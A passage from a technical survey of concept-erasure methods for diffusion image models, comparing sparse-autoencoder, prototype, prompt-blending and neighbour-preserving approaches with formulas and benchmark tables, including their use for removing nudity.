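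The block's output is a grid of 16 by 16 positions. Each position corresponds to a patch of the picture and holds a list of 1,280 numbers, $x$. The autoencoder processes every position separately. Its encoder expands $x$ into 20,480 candidate features, and the TopK step keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the list from those 32:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

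Here $b$ is a learned offset, and each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$, which is a column of the decoder matrix. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the offset plus a sum of up to 32 of these directions, each multiplied by its activation $z_i$. During training, the limit of 32 is an average over the batch, so detailed patches can use more features than plain background.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

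The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, with a weight of 1/32, reactivates features that have stopped responding to any input. The autoencoder is trained on unlabeled activations from all the denoising steps.

Labels come in afterwards, when Cywiński and Deja look for the features that belong to a target concept $c$. They collect activations from pictures that contain the concept, $D_c$, and from pictures that don't, $D_{\neg c}$. If $\mu(i,t,D)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ at denoising step $t$, the feature's importance score is

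$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu(i,t,D_c)}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_c)} - \frac{\mu(i,t,D_{\neg c})}{\sum_j \mu(j,t,D_{\neg c})}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of all activity. A feature that supplies 3% of the activity in pictures of dogs and 0.5% elsewhere scores 0.025, while one that is equally active everywhere scores zero. Very few features score highly. SAeUron selects a single feature per step for a style and an average of 1.9 for an object.

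While the model generates a picture, SAeUron checks the selected features at every position. If an activation $z_i$ exceeds the feature's average over the whole validation set, the method replaces it with $\gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c)\,z_i$, where the multiplier $\gamma_c$ is negative. It then decodes the features and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The net change at a position is

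$$\tilde{x} = x + \sum_i \big(\gamma_c\,\mu(i,t,D_c) - 1\big)\,z_i\,d_i$$

where the sum covers only the selected features that passed the check. If none did, the activation stays exactly as it was. A multiplier of zero would simply delete the feature, and a negative one pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Cywiński and Deja used −1 for every style, but some objects needed −30.

Heatmaps suggest that the selected features are active on the right part of the picture. The butterfly features, for example, were active on the butterfly but not the background, whatever the style. Still, SAeUron is better at removing styles than objects. In the comparison that Kim, Jung and colleagues published with SAEParate, SAeUron has an unlearning accuracy (UA) of 95.8% for styles and 78.8% for objects.

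### Why good reconstruction doesn't separate concepts

The training loss favors accurate reconstructions from few active features, but it doesn't specify what each feature should represent. UnlearnCanvas has 1,000 combinations of 20 objects and 50 styles. An autoencoder could represent these with 70 features, one for each object and one for each style, with two active at a time. It could also use 1,000 features, one for each combination. Both solutions stay within the limit of 32 active features, so if they reconstruct the pictures equally well, the loss does not favor the second. In the 70-feature solution, suppressing the "dog" feature removes dogs in every style, and suppressing the "cartoon" feature removes that style from every object.

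The same applies to "naked woman". Suppose the U-Net's activations add up like the text embeddings in the earlier example, with perpendicular directions $n$, $w$ and $m$ of length 1 for "naked", "woman" and "man". A feature that computes $\max(0,\; n^Tx + w^Tx - 1.5)$ would then have a value of 0.5 for a naked woman and zero for a clothed woman, a naked man or a clothed man, so an encoder with a cut-off can detect the combination. But separate features for "naked", "woman" and "man" would reconstruct the activations for all four pictures perfectly, so training may never produce one for "naked woman".

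Kim and colleagues found this kind of sharing in SAeUron's autoencoder. When they compared the patterns of active features for different objects, 93% of the samples were closest to the average pattern for their own object, so the whole pattern was usually enough to identify the object. However, the average patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.73, and the method often selected the same feature for more than one object. Because SAeUron suppresses individual features, suppressing a shared feature to erase one object also removes part of another.

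### One feature for each concept

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, address a different problem, which is that the autoencoder may spread one concept over many features. They start with an autoencoder trained in the ordinary way and assign each of the benchmark's 70 objects and styles to its highest-scoring feature. They then continue the training with labels and an additional loss. For a sample that contains the set of concepts $T$, this loss is

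$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{assign}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T} -\log s(v_c)$$

where $v_c$ is the value of the concept's assigned feature before the TopK step and $s$ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the assigned feature is strongly active. A further term penalises correlation between features assigned to objects and features assigned to styles, and another keeps activations low overall.

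The extra training concentrated the concepts as intended. For flowers, the highest importance score rose from 0.017 to 0.040. Using one feature per concept also makes the method easier to tune, because only the multiplier has to be chosen. Cassano and colleagues count seven trials per concept, compared with 210 for SAeUron, which would require testing seven multipliers with up to 30 different numbers of features.

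A feature assigned to one concept can still respond to similar concepts. The assignment loss rewards the "dog" feature for being active on dogs, but doesn't directly penalize it for being active on cats. The correlation penalty doesn't help, because it compares objects only with styles, not with other objects. In SAeUron, cats and dogs had the same most active feature at 10 of the denoising steps, and the main version of SAEmnesia left that number unchanged. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts within a group still interfere.

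SAEmnesia's headline improvement over SAeUron also depends on which SAeUron result is the baseline. SAEmnesia scored 91.5% for erasing objects, averaged over UA, retention of other objects and retention of styles. The paper reports 82.3% for its own rerun of SAeUron, but Kim and colleagues got 89.4% when they reran SAeUron from the official code. Against that figure, the gain is about two percentage points instead of nine.

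### How SAEParate trains concepts apart

SAEParate, which Kim and colleagues published in May 2026, lets a concept use several features but trains the autoencoder to use different features for different concepts. It keeps SAeUron's importance score and suppression rule, and changes the training loss and the encoder.

The new loss compares samples within a training batch, so each sample needs at least one other with the same label. To provide these, Kim and colleagues sort a concept's activations by denoising step and pair neighbours, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on. The two activations in a pair share a concept and come from nearly the same stage of denoising, so they should have similar features.

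To compare whole pictures, the method has to combine the features from all 256 positions. A simple average would mix the dog with the grass around it. SAEParate instead weights each position by how strongly the U-Net's cross-attention connects it to the words that name the concept. Let $A_{i,h,p,k}$ be the attention from position $p$ to text token $k$ in sample $i$, where $h$ numbers the layer's $H$ parallel attention calculations, and let $C_i$ be the tokens that name the concept. The weight of a position is its share of the total attention to those tokens:

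$$\alpha_{i,p} = \frac{\sum_{k \in C_i}\frac{1}{H}\sum_h A_{i,h,p,k}}{\sum_{p'}\sum_{k \in C_i}\frac{1}{H}\sum_h A_{i,h,p',k}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_p \alpha_{i,p}\,z_{i,p}$$

The vector $r_i$ summarises the feature values of the whole sample before the TopK step. SAEParate scales it to length 1, giving $u_i = r_i/\|r_i\|$, so $u_i^Tu_j$ is the cosine similarity between samples $i$ and $j$.

The contrastive loss makes samples of the same concept more similar and samples of different concepts less so. For a batch of $N$ samples, where $P(i)$ is the set of other samples with the same label as sample $i$, it is

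$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(u_i^Tu_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(u_i^Tu_k/\tau)}$$

The fraction is close to one when sample $j$ is much more similar to sample $i$ than the rest of the batch is. The constant $\tau$, set to 0.07, magnifies small differences in similarity. Unlike SAEmnesia's assignment loss, this one directly penalises a cat for having the same features as a dog. The full training loss is

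$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.1 for objects, 0.01 for styles and 1 for combinations of the two.

SAeUron's encoder multiplies the activation by a single matrix, which limits how far training can rearrange overlapping concepts. SAEParate inserts another layer:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_2\,g(W_1(x - b) + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The function $g$ is GeLU, a smoother version defined as $g(a) = a\,\Phi(a)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. The TopK step follows as before. Because the decoder is still a single matrix, each feature still has one direction $d_i$, and the suppression rule works unchanged.

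### Extra weight on near misses

Combinations need one more change to the loss. When the target is "Dogs in Cartoon style", two samples count as the same concept only if both the object and the style match. Dogs in another style and flowers in cartoon style each share one attribute with the target, and erasure is most likely to damage these pictures. Kim and colleagues call them hard negatives and multiply their terms in the denominator by 4. This has the same effect as raising their cosine similarity by $\tau\log 4$, or about 0.10, so training has to push them further away.

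Suppose a sample has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner, 0.8 to a hard negative and 0.2 to an unrelated picture. The extra weight lowers the fraction in the loss from 0.81 to 0.51 and raises the loss from 0.21 to 0.67. The unrelated picture contributes almost nothing with or without the weight, because it is already far from the sample. For "naked woman", the hard negatives would be clothed women and naked men, which are also difficult to preserve with a matrix edit.

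### Erasing dogs only in cartoon style

Kim and colleagues tested 50 combinations from UnlearnCanvas on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They measured how often the edited model lost the target combination, and how well it kept pictures that shared the target's style, shared its object, or shared neither:

| Method | Target removed | Same style kept | Same object kept | Unrelated kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
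| UCE | 76.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 35.4% | 30.4% |
| ESD | 91.4% | 4.9% | 14.7% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| SAEmnesia | 81.0% | 59.6% | 11.2% | 54.6% | 51.6% |
| SAeUron | 63.0% | 17.0% | 75.8% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| SalUn | 42.2% | 62.5% | 70.9% | 87.3% | 65.7% |
| SAEParate | 94.1% | 93.5% | 91.7% | 98.8% | 94.5% |

ESD usually removed the target, but it also removed almost everything that shared its style or object. SAeUron mostly damaged the style, as one would expect if it suppressed features that all cartoons share. SAEmnesia mostly damaged the object. Its original version doesn't handle combinations, so Kim and colleagues adapted it by assigning one feature to each pair. Only SAEParate removed the combination while preserving both the style and the object.

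Its advantage is much smaller when the target is a single object, where it averaged 95.1%, compared with 94.3% for SalUn and 90.0% for SAeUron. Almost all of the gain over SAeUron came from removing more of the target, since the two methods preserved other content about equally well. The larger advantage on combinations therefore supports the idea that shared features are the main obstacle to erasing a combination.

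Longer training doesn't explain the improvement. When Kim and colleagues trained SAeUron's object autoencoder for 40 epochs, as long as SAEParate's, SAeUron's average fell slightly, from 89.4% to 88.6%. The choice of block doesn't explain it either. When they moved both methods from up.1.1 to up.1.2, SAEParate still preserved 96.9% of unrelated combinations, while SAeUron preserved 54.6%.

However, SAEParate had an advantage in this test because Kim and colleagues drew at least a fifth of each training batch from the 50 combinations they later erased, whereas SAeUron's autoencoder learned without labels. Erasing any other combination might require training a new autoencoder, which took 69 hours on one high-end GPU. A test with single styles suggests that erasure would be less effective without retraining. When SAEParate's autoencoder had trained on only half of the styles, UA was 97.0% for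 those styles and 72.6% for the unfamiliar ones. SAeUron's UA for the unfamiliar styles was 51.0%.

Stronger suppression removed more of the targets but kept slightly fewer of the pictures that shared one attribute. When every combination used the same multiplier, a value of −1 removed about 60% of the targets and kept 88% of these related pictures, while −11 removed about 96% and kept 83%. In a version trained on less data, rewording the prompts with synonyms for the objects and descriptions in place of the style names lowered UA from 86.2% to 81.3%. Retention hardly changed, so the main effect of unusual wording was that less of the target content was removed.

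### Which parts of SAEParate matter

To find out what each component adds, Kim and colleagues trained several versions on an eighth of the data and used them to erase single objects. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the average patterns of different objects, where lower means better separated:

| Version | Target removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
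| SAeUron | 58.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 0.73 |
| Extra encoder layer only | 47.6% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 0.64 |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.8% | 95.2% | 91.6% | 0.71 |
| Both, without attention weights | 79.4% | 97.3% | 95.6% | – |
| Full SAEParate | 95.6% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 0.06 |

The contrastive loss makes the largest difference. Without it, a more powerful encoder removes less of the target than SAeUron does, because it is trained only to reconstruct well. The loss alone raises UA by 26 percentage points but barely lowers the similarity between objects. The objects' patterns separate clearly only when the encoder also has the additional layer. Replacing the attention weights with a simple average lowers UA by 16 points, probably because the background then affects what the autoencoder learns about each object.

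A separate test on the full data varied only the function $g$ in the additional layer. With no function, the two matrices are equivalent to one, and UA was 74.0%. UA rose to 90.9% with ReLU and 95.2% with GeLU, while the retention of other objects fell slightly, from 97.3% to 95.9%. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the version with only the contrastive loss, whose encoder is also equivalent to a single matrix, reached 83.8% with much less data.

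Separating the concepts makes the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations less accurate. The usual measure of this is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total squared variation of the activations around their mean. After equally long training, it was 0.172 for SAeUron and 0.217 for SAEParate. The larger error should do little harm to most pictures, because the method adds the reconstruction error back and leaves a position unchanged if no selected feature passes the check. CLIP scores are consistent with this, at 29.2 for SAeUron and 29.3 for SAEParate.

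### One dog breed among fourteen

Labelling every concept a model should keep would be impractical. Kim and colleagues therefore tried a version with only two labels, "forget" for golden retrievers and a single "retain" label for 13 other dog breeds. The contrastive loss then pushes golden retrievers away from the other breeds but also pulls those breeds towards each other. Only the reconstruction loss still trains the autoencoder to distinguish a poodle from a beagle.

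| Method | Golden retrievers removed | Other breeds kept |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 75.0% | 33.1% |
| TRUST | 100.0% | 68.8% |
| SAEParate | 100.0% | 77.2% |

TRUST, a 2026 method, fine-tunes only the cross-attention weights most relevant to the target. SAEParate removed the target as effectively as TRUST and kept more of the other breeds, but still lost almost a quarter of them. The comparison doesn't include FADE, which kept 93% of close neighbours in the earlier tests on dogs, flowers and birds. Those tests used different targets and classifiers, so the two figures don't show whether SAEParate or FADE is better.

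For nudity, someone could put naked women in the "forget" group and clothed women, naked men and clothed men in the "retain" group. The "retain" group would need plenty of clothed women, or the autoencoder could run into SalUn's problem and learn features for women in general.

### Features that split or absorb one another

Like ordinary sparse autoencoders, SAEParate is prone to feature splitting and feature absorption. In feature splitting, several features each cover part of a concept. One might represent nude women in photographs and another nude women in paintings, so suppressing only the first would leave the second intact. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general one should cover. A feature for "naked woman" might be inactive on a bathing scene because a feature for bathing scenes already describes it. Kim and colleagues warn that either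 problem can leave part of the target concept in place.

They suggest that newer types of autoencoder may help, and they tested one called Matryoshka, which trains small sets of features inside larger ones so that the first features have to capture broad concepts by themselves. Combining it with SAEParate gave an average of 95.0% on single objects, compared with 89.3% for Matryoshka alone and 95.2% for SAEParate alone with the same amount of data. The test gives no evidence that the combination solves splitting or absorption.

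Attacks can also bring a concept back. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a short string of text that makes the model produce the target again. It reduced SAEParate's UA on objects from 94.9% to 49.7%, and SAeUron's from 83.7% to 34.2%. Cywiński and Deja argue that such figures exaggerate the damage. SAeUron often leaves no object in the picture, but the classifier still assigns an object label, and the attack counts as a success if that label happens to be the target. After successful attacks on SAeUron, the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the target's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240.

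### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the results on newer models are weaker. Stable Diffusion 3.5 has no separate cross-attention layers. Its transformer blocks update the text and the image together, so information about the target can remain in the text and return to the image after the autoencoder has removed it. Kim and colleagues tried a simplified SAEParate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, attaching the autoencoder to the image part of block 8 out of 24. Removal improved, with UA rising from 43.3% with SAeUron to 71.7%, but the retention of other objects fell from 70.8% to 60.3%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SAEParate had improved removal without much effect on retention.

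SAEmnesia had a similar result on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. An autoencoder trained without labels removed 13.9% of the target objects and kept 85.6% of the others. SAEmnesia removed 63.6% and kept 45.2%, for an average of 54.4%. An unedited model would average 50%, since it removes nothing and keeps everything.

Both tests used classifiers trained on UnlearnCanvas pictures, and these classifiers may misjudge pictures from another model. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the comparison between methods on the same model is still informative.

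### Activations outside the normal range

In June 2026, Cassano and colleagues published *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, which objects to the suppression step. Three of them had also worked on SAEmnesia. They accept that the features are good at finding a concept, but argue that multiplying those features by large negative numbers produces activations the U-Net never encounters in normal use.

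If a feature has an average activation of 2 on the target and a current activation of 3, the suppression formula with a multiplier of −20 changes that 3 to −120, although features normally don't go below zero. The decoder passes the change on to the U-Net, whose later layers have to process it.

Cassano and colleagues compared activations before and after suppression, using the median multiplier for each method. They also counted defective pictures with the same vision-language model as in their nudity test. Besides SAeUron and SAEmnesia, they tested G-SAE, a labelled autoencoder that they adapted from language models, and an autoencoder for SDXL Turbo:

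| Method | Values outside the normal range | Defective pictures | Defective after patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Without erasure, the defect rate was 2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% for SDXL Turbo. The software may have undercounted defects. In a check of 150 pictures, 18 people judged 90.7% of those from SAEmnesia to be defective, while the software flagged 39.5%.

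Their remedy, patch replacement, uses the autoencoder only as a detector. It marks every position where a selected feature exceeds its average, then copies in the activation from a randomly chosen unmarked position of the same picture:

$$\tilde{X}_p = (1 - M_p)\,X_p + M_p\,X_q, \qquad q \text{ drawn at random from positions with } M_q = 0$$

Here $X_p$ is the activation at position $p$, and $M_p$ is 1 where the detector found the concept and 0 elsewhere. Each replacement is an activation that the U-Net itself produced, and the method has no multiplier to tune. The method also marks the immediate neighbours of each detected position, because traces of an object extend beyond its outline. UA for SAeUron's features was 85.4% with this margin and 49.1% without it.

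On UnlearnCanvas, the effect of patch replacement on removal depended on the autoencoder. UA rose from 78.1% to 94.0% with G-SAE's features and stayed at about 14% with the SDXL Turbo autoencoder. With SAeUron's features, UA fell from 87.2% to 85.4%, but style retention rose from 74.1% to 86.6%. With SAEmnesia's, UA fell from 94.7% to 91.4% and style retention rose from 88.5% to 98.0%. People who compared pairs of pictures chose the new method over SAEmnesia's original one in 885 of the 927 cases where they had a preference. In another 231 cases, they rated both pictures as bad.

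The improvement varied widely between objects. With SAeUron's features, the share of defective pictures fell from 98.0% to 3.9% when the target was birds, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs. For humans the share stayed at 31.4%, which is discouraging for applying the method to nudity.

Nobody has published the same test for SAEParate. Its multipliers are mostly smaller, at −0.1 for many objects and between −1 and −11 for combinations, but their effect also depends on the size of the activations they multiply. High UA doesn't rule out defects in the edited pictures, because a grey patch also counts as a removal. FID is little help either, since Kim and colleagues use it to check the retained pictures. In their comparison, SAeUron had a respectable FID of 62.2, although more than half of its edited pictures had defects in the test by Cassano and colleagues.

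Patch replacement also suits some targets better than others. Replacing a horse with background is a reasonable way to erase it. But if the detector marks a naked woman, the method would probably replace her body with background instead of giving her clothes. A close-up would leave few unmarked positions to copy from, and if the detector marks the whole picture, the method uses random noise instead.

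## Other ways to draw a finer boundary

SAEParate separates a target from its neighbours by training an autoencoder on labelled examples. Other methods mark the boundary with clusters of images, reference pictures, matched prompts or lists of related concepts. They also split concepts for two purposes, with opposite consequences for male and female nudity.

### Two reasons to split a concept

Let $F$ stand for naked women, $M$ for naked men and $R$ for everything else the model should keep. Someone who lists $F$ and $M$ separately may want either of two results:

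- **Coverage:** erase $F$ and $M$, and keep $R$. Naming each part makes it less likely that the edit misses one.
- **Selection:** erase $F$, and keep both $M$ and $R$.

Coverage (erasing both male and female nudity) and selection (erasing only one) use the same list of body parts but differ in training and tests. A NudeNet count of zero for men is a success for coverage but a failure for selection that targets only female nudity. Coverage is also easier, because the model has to separate nudity from other content but not naked women from naked men. The gender-balanced forget sets proposed for SalUn help with coverage.

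### Sixteen prototypes for "sexual"

*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, March 2026) splits each broad concept into several prototypes to cover it more fully. They argue that a single direction in the embedding space can represent Snoopy but not "sexual" or "violence", which take many visual forms. Their method steers each image away from the prototype that best matches the prompt.

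To find the prototypes, they write 400 pairs of prompts, one with the concept and one without it. In one pair, the only change is from "artistic nude silhouette" to "casual clothing". They generate four images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same seeds for both prompts in a pair, and convert the images to CLIP embeddings. Within each pair, they subtract the embedding of every image without the concept from that of every image with it, which gives 16 differences, or 6,400 across all pairs. They then group the differences into 16 clusters with k-means, and the average of each cluster is a prototype.

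These prototypes describe images, but Stable Diffusion needs text. Cai and colleagues therefore train a short sequence of artificial word embeddings $p_k$ for each prototype, until CLIP's text encoder gives an output that points in the prototype's direction. When a user enters a prompt $c$, the method finds the most similar prototype $k^*$. If the similarity is above a threshold, it adds a third term to classifier-free guidance:

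$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)] - \beta\,[\epsilon(z_t, p_{k^*}) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

Safe Latent Diffusion also subtracts an unwanted concept in this way, but it uses the same list of words for every prompt.

Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images, flagged 54.5% of the images the unedited model generated from I2P's sexual prompts. With the prototypes, it flagged 1.7%, compared with 8.6% for RECE and 16.4% for ESD. TRCE, which changes the weights and uses no prototypes, also reached 1.7%. The prototypes also worked on newer models. They reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts from a collection called P4D from 71% to 17% on SDXL and from 72% to 9% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

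To interpret the prototypes for "sexual", Cai and colleagues looked up the closest words in CLIP's vocabulary and sorted the prototypes into five groups:

| Group | Prototypes | Some of the closest words |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit female nudity | 4 | nude, topless, breast |
| Lingerie and swimwear | 3 | lingerie, garter, bikini |
| Male and masculine | 2 | shirtless, wrestlers, bearded |
| Artistic and stylised | 4 | gothic, sculpted, photography |
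| Other | 3 | pinup, curves, portrait |

The clustering produced separate male and female groups even though it had no labels for sex. The words listed for the male prototypes describe shirtless wrestlers and hairy or bearded men, and none of them is "nude" or "naked". The male prototypes' similarity to their closest words is also lower, at most 0.14 compared with 0.18 to 0.21 for the female group. This resembles the skew of the word "nudity", although the clusters also depend on the content of the 400 prompts. The group names are an interpretation, and the closest word to one of the "female" prototypes is "shirtless".

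Cai and colleagues use all 16 prototypes for erasure and never tried to keep one group. Deleting the two male prototypes probably wouldn't spare naked men, because a prompt for a naked man would then match the closest remaining prototype, such as the one for "nude" and "naked". A better approach would be to keep the male prototypes but apply no guidance when one of them is the best match. That would still depend on the prompt's wording, and it couldn't treat a naked woman and a naked man in the same picture differently.

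### Blended prompts and reference pictures

ESD trains on one phrase, so a different wording may still produce the target. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, April 2026) describes TICoE, which trains on a continuous range of wordings together with pictures of the target.

A language model first writes a set of $N$ prompts for the concept, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". At each training step, TICoE blends their embeddings $e_i$ with random weights:

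$$e_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i e_i, \qquad w_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

Because the weights are never negative and sum to one, the blend always lies between the original prompts and can't drift towards unrelated meanings.

The unedited model generates the pictures from the prompt "a photo of [target]". TICoE adds noise to a picture's latent and makes copies at 100%, 75% and 50% of its size, so that a small transformer can combine fine detail with the overall layout. It adds the transformer's output to the latent and then trains the U-Net with ESD's reversed guidance.

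An earlier method, Co-Erasing, also trained on reference pictures, but it damaged objects that merely looked like the target. Li and colleagues tested for this by erasing "gun" and then asking for objects with a similar shape or context. The last column gives the success rate of an attack that optimises the prompt to bring guns back:

| Model | Phone kept | Camera kept | Umbrella kept | Attack success |
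|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 98% | 93% | 96% | – |
| TICoE | 96% | 92% | 96% | 2% |
| UCE | 94% | 87% | 94% | 36% |
| ESD | 80% | 68% | 93% | 20% |
| Co-Erasing | 53% | 40% | 56% | 10% |

The attack succeeded 38% of the time without the blended prompts and 16% of the time without the multi-scale pictures. The best number of prompts is less clear, since more didn't always help. The attack succeeded 12% of the time with 20 prompts and 20% with 40.

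To test nudity erasure, Li and colleagues generated images from all the I2P prompts, and NudeNet's counts fell close to zero. A low count doesn't show whether the model can still generate similar but acceptable scenes, such as yoga or showering, which can share poses or settings with nude pictures.

The blended prompts improve coverage of the target, while the reference pictures are meant to protect things outside it. Neither protects one kind of nudity when another is removed, because the loss has no term for retained concepts. If the prompt is "a photo of nudity", nearly all the reference pictures will probably show women. Adding prompts and pictures of naked men would improve coverage, but preserving the model's ability to generate naked men would require a new term in the loss.

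### Prompt pairs that differ only in nudity

*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) looks for the features that change when nudity is the only difference between two prompts. It used GPT-5.5 to write 100 such pairs. One pair, for example, describes "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman", with the same style and image quality.

Like SAeUron, PEAK trains a sparse autoencoder on the block up.1.1, but with 1,280 features instead of 20,480. It scores each feature $f$ separately on the nude prompts and on their partners:

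$$S_f = \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Z_{t,f}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f \in \text{top}_t]\Big)$$

Here $Z_{t,f}$ is the feature's average activation at denoising step $t$, and $\text{top}_t$ is the set of the most active features at that step. A feature needs to be both strong and consistently prominent to score highly. PEAK selects the features that score above a threshold on the nude prompts but not on their partners:

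$$\mathcal{F} = \{f : S_f^{\text{nude}} > \tau_{\text{nude}}, \;\; S_f^{\text{partner}} \leq \tau_{\text{partner}}\}$$

A feature that responds to women in general should score highly on both prompts, so the second condition excludes it. The pairs therefore hold sex constant and isolate nakedness. Separating the sexes would require pairs that vary sex and hold nakedness constant.

SAeUron suppresses its features each time the model draws a picture. PEAK uses them to retrain the cross-attention layers for 100 steps, with the loss

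$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pres}}$$

The first term is the mean square of the selected features' activations, so training pushes them towards zero. The second is the mean squared change in all the other features. Without this second term, the model produced no detectable nudity, but its FID on COCO rose from 42 to 185. After training, the model runs without the autoencoder, so a user cannot disable the erasure by removing it.

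On I2P, total detections of exposed body parts fell from 582 to 6. Detections of female breasts and genitals fell from 273 to 1, and those of male ones from 24 to 1, so the gap between the sexes almost disappeared. ESD left 18 female and 5 male detections in the same test.

The same table supports the suspicion that detector settings explain some of the male counts in other papers. Jiang and colleagues detected male genitals once with ReCARE and never with STEREO, while Kim, Lee and colleagues reported 22 and 15 detections. Jiang and colleagues used the lower confidence threshold, which should have given higher counts.

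They also switched off six of the selected features, in groups, to see what each group controlled:

| Features switched off | Armpits | Bellies | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Two armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| One belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Three breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |
| All six | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Each group of features had its largest effect on its own body part, although turning off the three breast features also removed most of the armpits and bellies. It left only 7 of the 283 breasts. Since 19 of the 283 were male, at least 12 male ones must have been removed. The features seem to divide nudity by body part rather than by sex.

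PEAK suits the goal of coverage, because it erases nudity as a whole and protects what the partner prompts describe. That protection may be weaker for women than it appears from the pairs. Of the 15 published pairs, seven mention a woman or a goddess, two mention a man, and six mention neither, such as "artistic nude figure" paired with "artistic figure". In those six, Stable Diffusion may draw a woman for the nude prompt and a man for its partner, which would let features for women pass the test for what to erase. Naming the sex in every pair would prevent this. Jiang and colleagues measured preservation on COCO captions, which wouldn't necessarily reveal a loss of women.

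The method could be adapted for selection, but simply replacing the partner "a woman" with "a naked man" would isolate femaleness, and the edit would then remove clothed women too. A feature for naked women would have to pass both comparisons:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{f : S_f^{\text{naked woman}} > \tau_1, \;\; S_f^{\text{woman}} \leq \tau_2, \;\; S_f^{\text{naked man}} \leq \tau_3\}$$

This set could be empty, because PEAK's autoencoder, like SAeUron's, may never learn a feature for the combination.

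### Similar neighbours

FADE, the method that kept 93% of close neighbours in the tests on dogs, flowers and birds, defines the boundary from the outside. Thakral and colleagues compare the target $c$ with other concepts through their average image features $\mu$:

$$\text{sim}(c, c') = \frac{\mu_c^T\mu_{c'}}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu_{c'}\|}$$

The most similar concepts become the neighbours to protect. The training loss then has separate parts for removing the target, preserving its neighbours and guiding the edit.

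This is selection, since one breed disappears while the others stay. For "naked woman", a search by similarity would probably find "naked man", which could then be added to the list of neighbours to protect. But similarity doesn't indicate whether a neighbour is acceptable. The search could also find "topless woman" and "nude model", and protecting those would defeat the purpose of the erasure. The neighbour tests didn't include people, so they don't show how serious this problem would be.

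### Siblings as substitutes

In the 2026 version of *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also require a neighbour to belong to the same parent category as the target but have different defining attributes. They call such neighbours "sibling exclusive concepts". For "cat", a raccoon or a wolf qualifies, but a kitten is too similar and a chair too different.

Siblings can also serve as substitutes for the target. To find out how much the choice of substitute matters, Zhang and colleagues erased ten targets, including cats, knives and the Eiffel Tower, with five kinds of substitute. They measured how far the edit lowered the model's score for the target and for its neighbours:

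| Kind of substitute | Example for "cat" | Drop for target | Drop for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps with the target | kitten | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Looks similar | tiger | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| Generic or empty | animal | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| Sibling | raccoon | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | chair | 25.3% | 4.5% |

An unrelated substitute removed the most but did about twice as much damage to the neighbours as a sibling did. Siblings removed more than generic substitutes and did slightly less damage.

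SELECT automates the choice in four steps:

1. A language model proposes siblings of the target.
2. A second language model, BERT, estimates how strongly each sibling evokes words associated with the target, and SELECT drops those that evoke them most. This reduces the risk that a prompt with "wound" and "stain" brings back blood after the erasure of "blood".
3. SELECT puts each remaining sibling into prompts in place of the target and checks how natural the text is. The most natural one becomes the substitute.
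4. The next best siblings go on the list of retained concepts.

For a sibling $a$, a target $c$ and a set of prompts $P$, the third step uses the score

$$\text{CoS}(a, c) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{\text{PPL}(p)}{\text{PPL}(p[c \to a])}$$

where $p[c \to a]$ is the prompt after the replacement. PPL is perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model finds more predictable. An existing method, such as SPEED or MACE, then carries out the edit.

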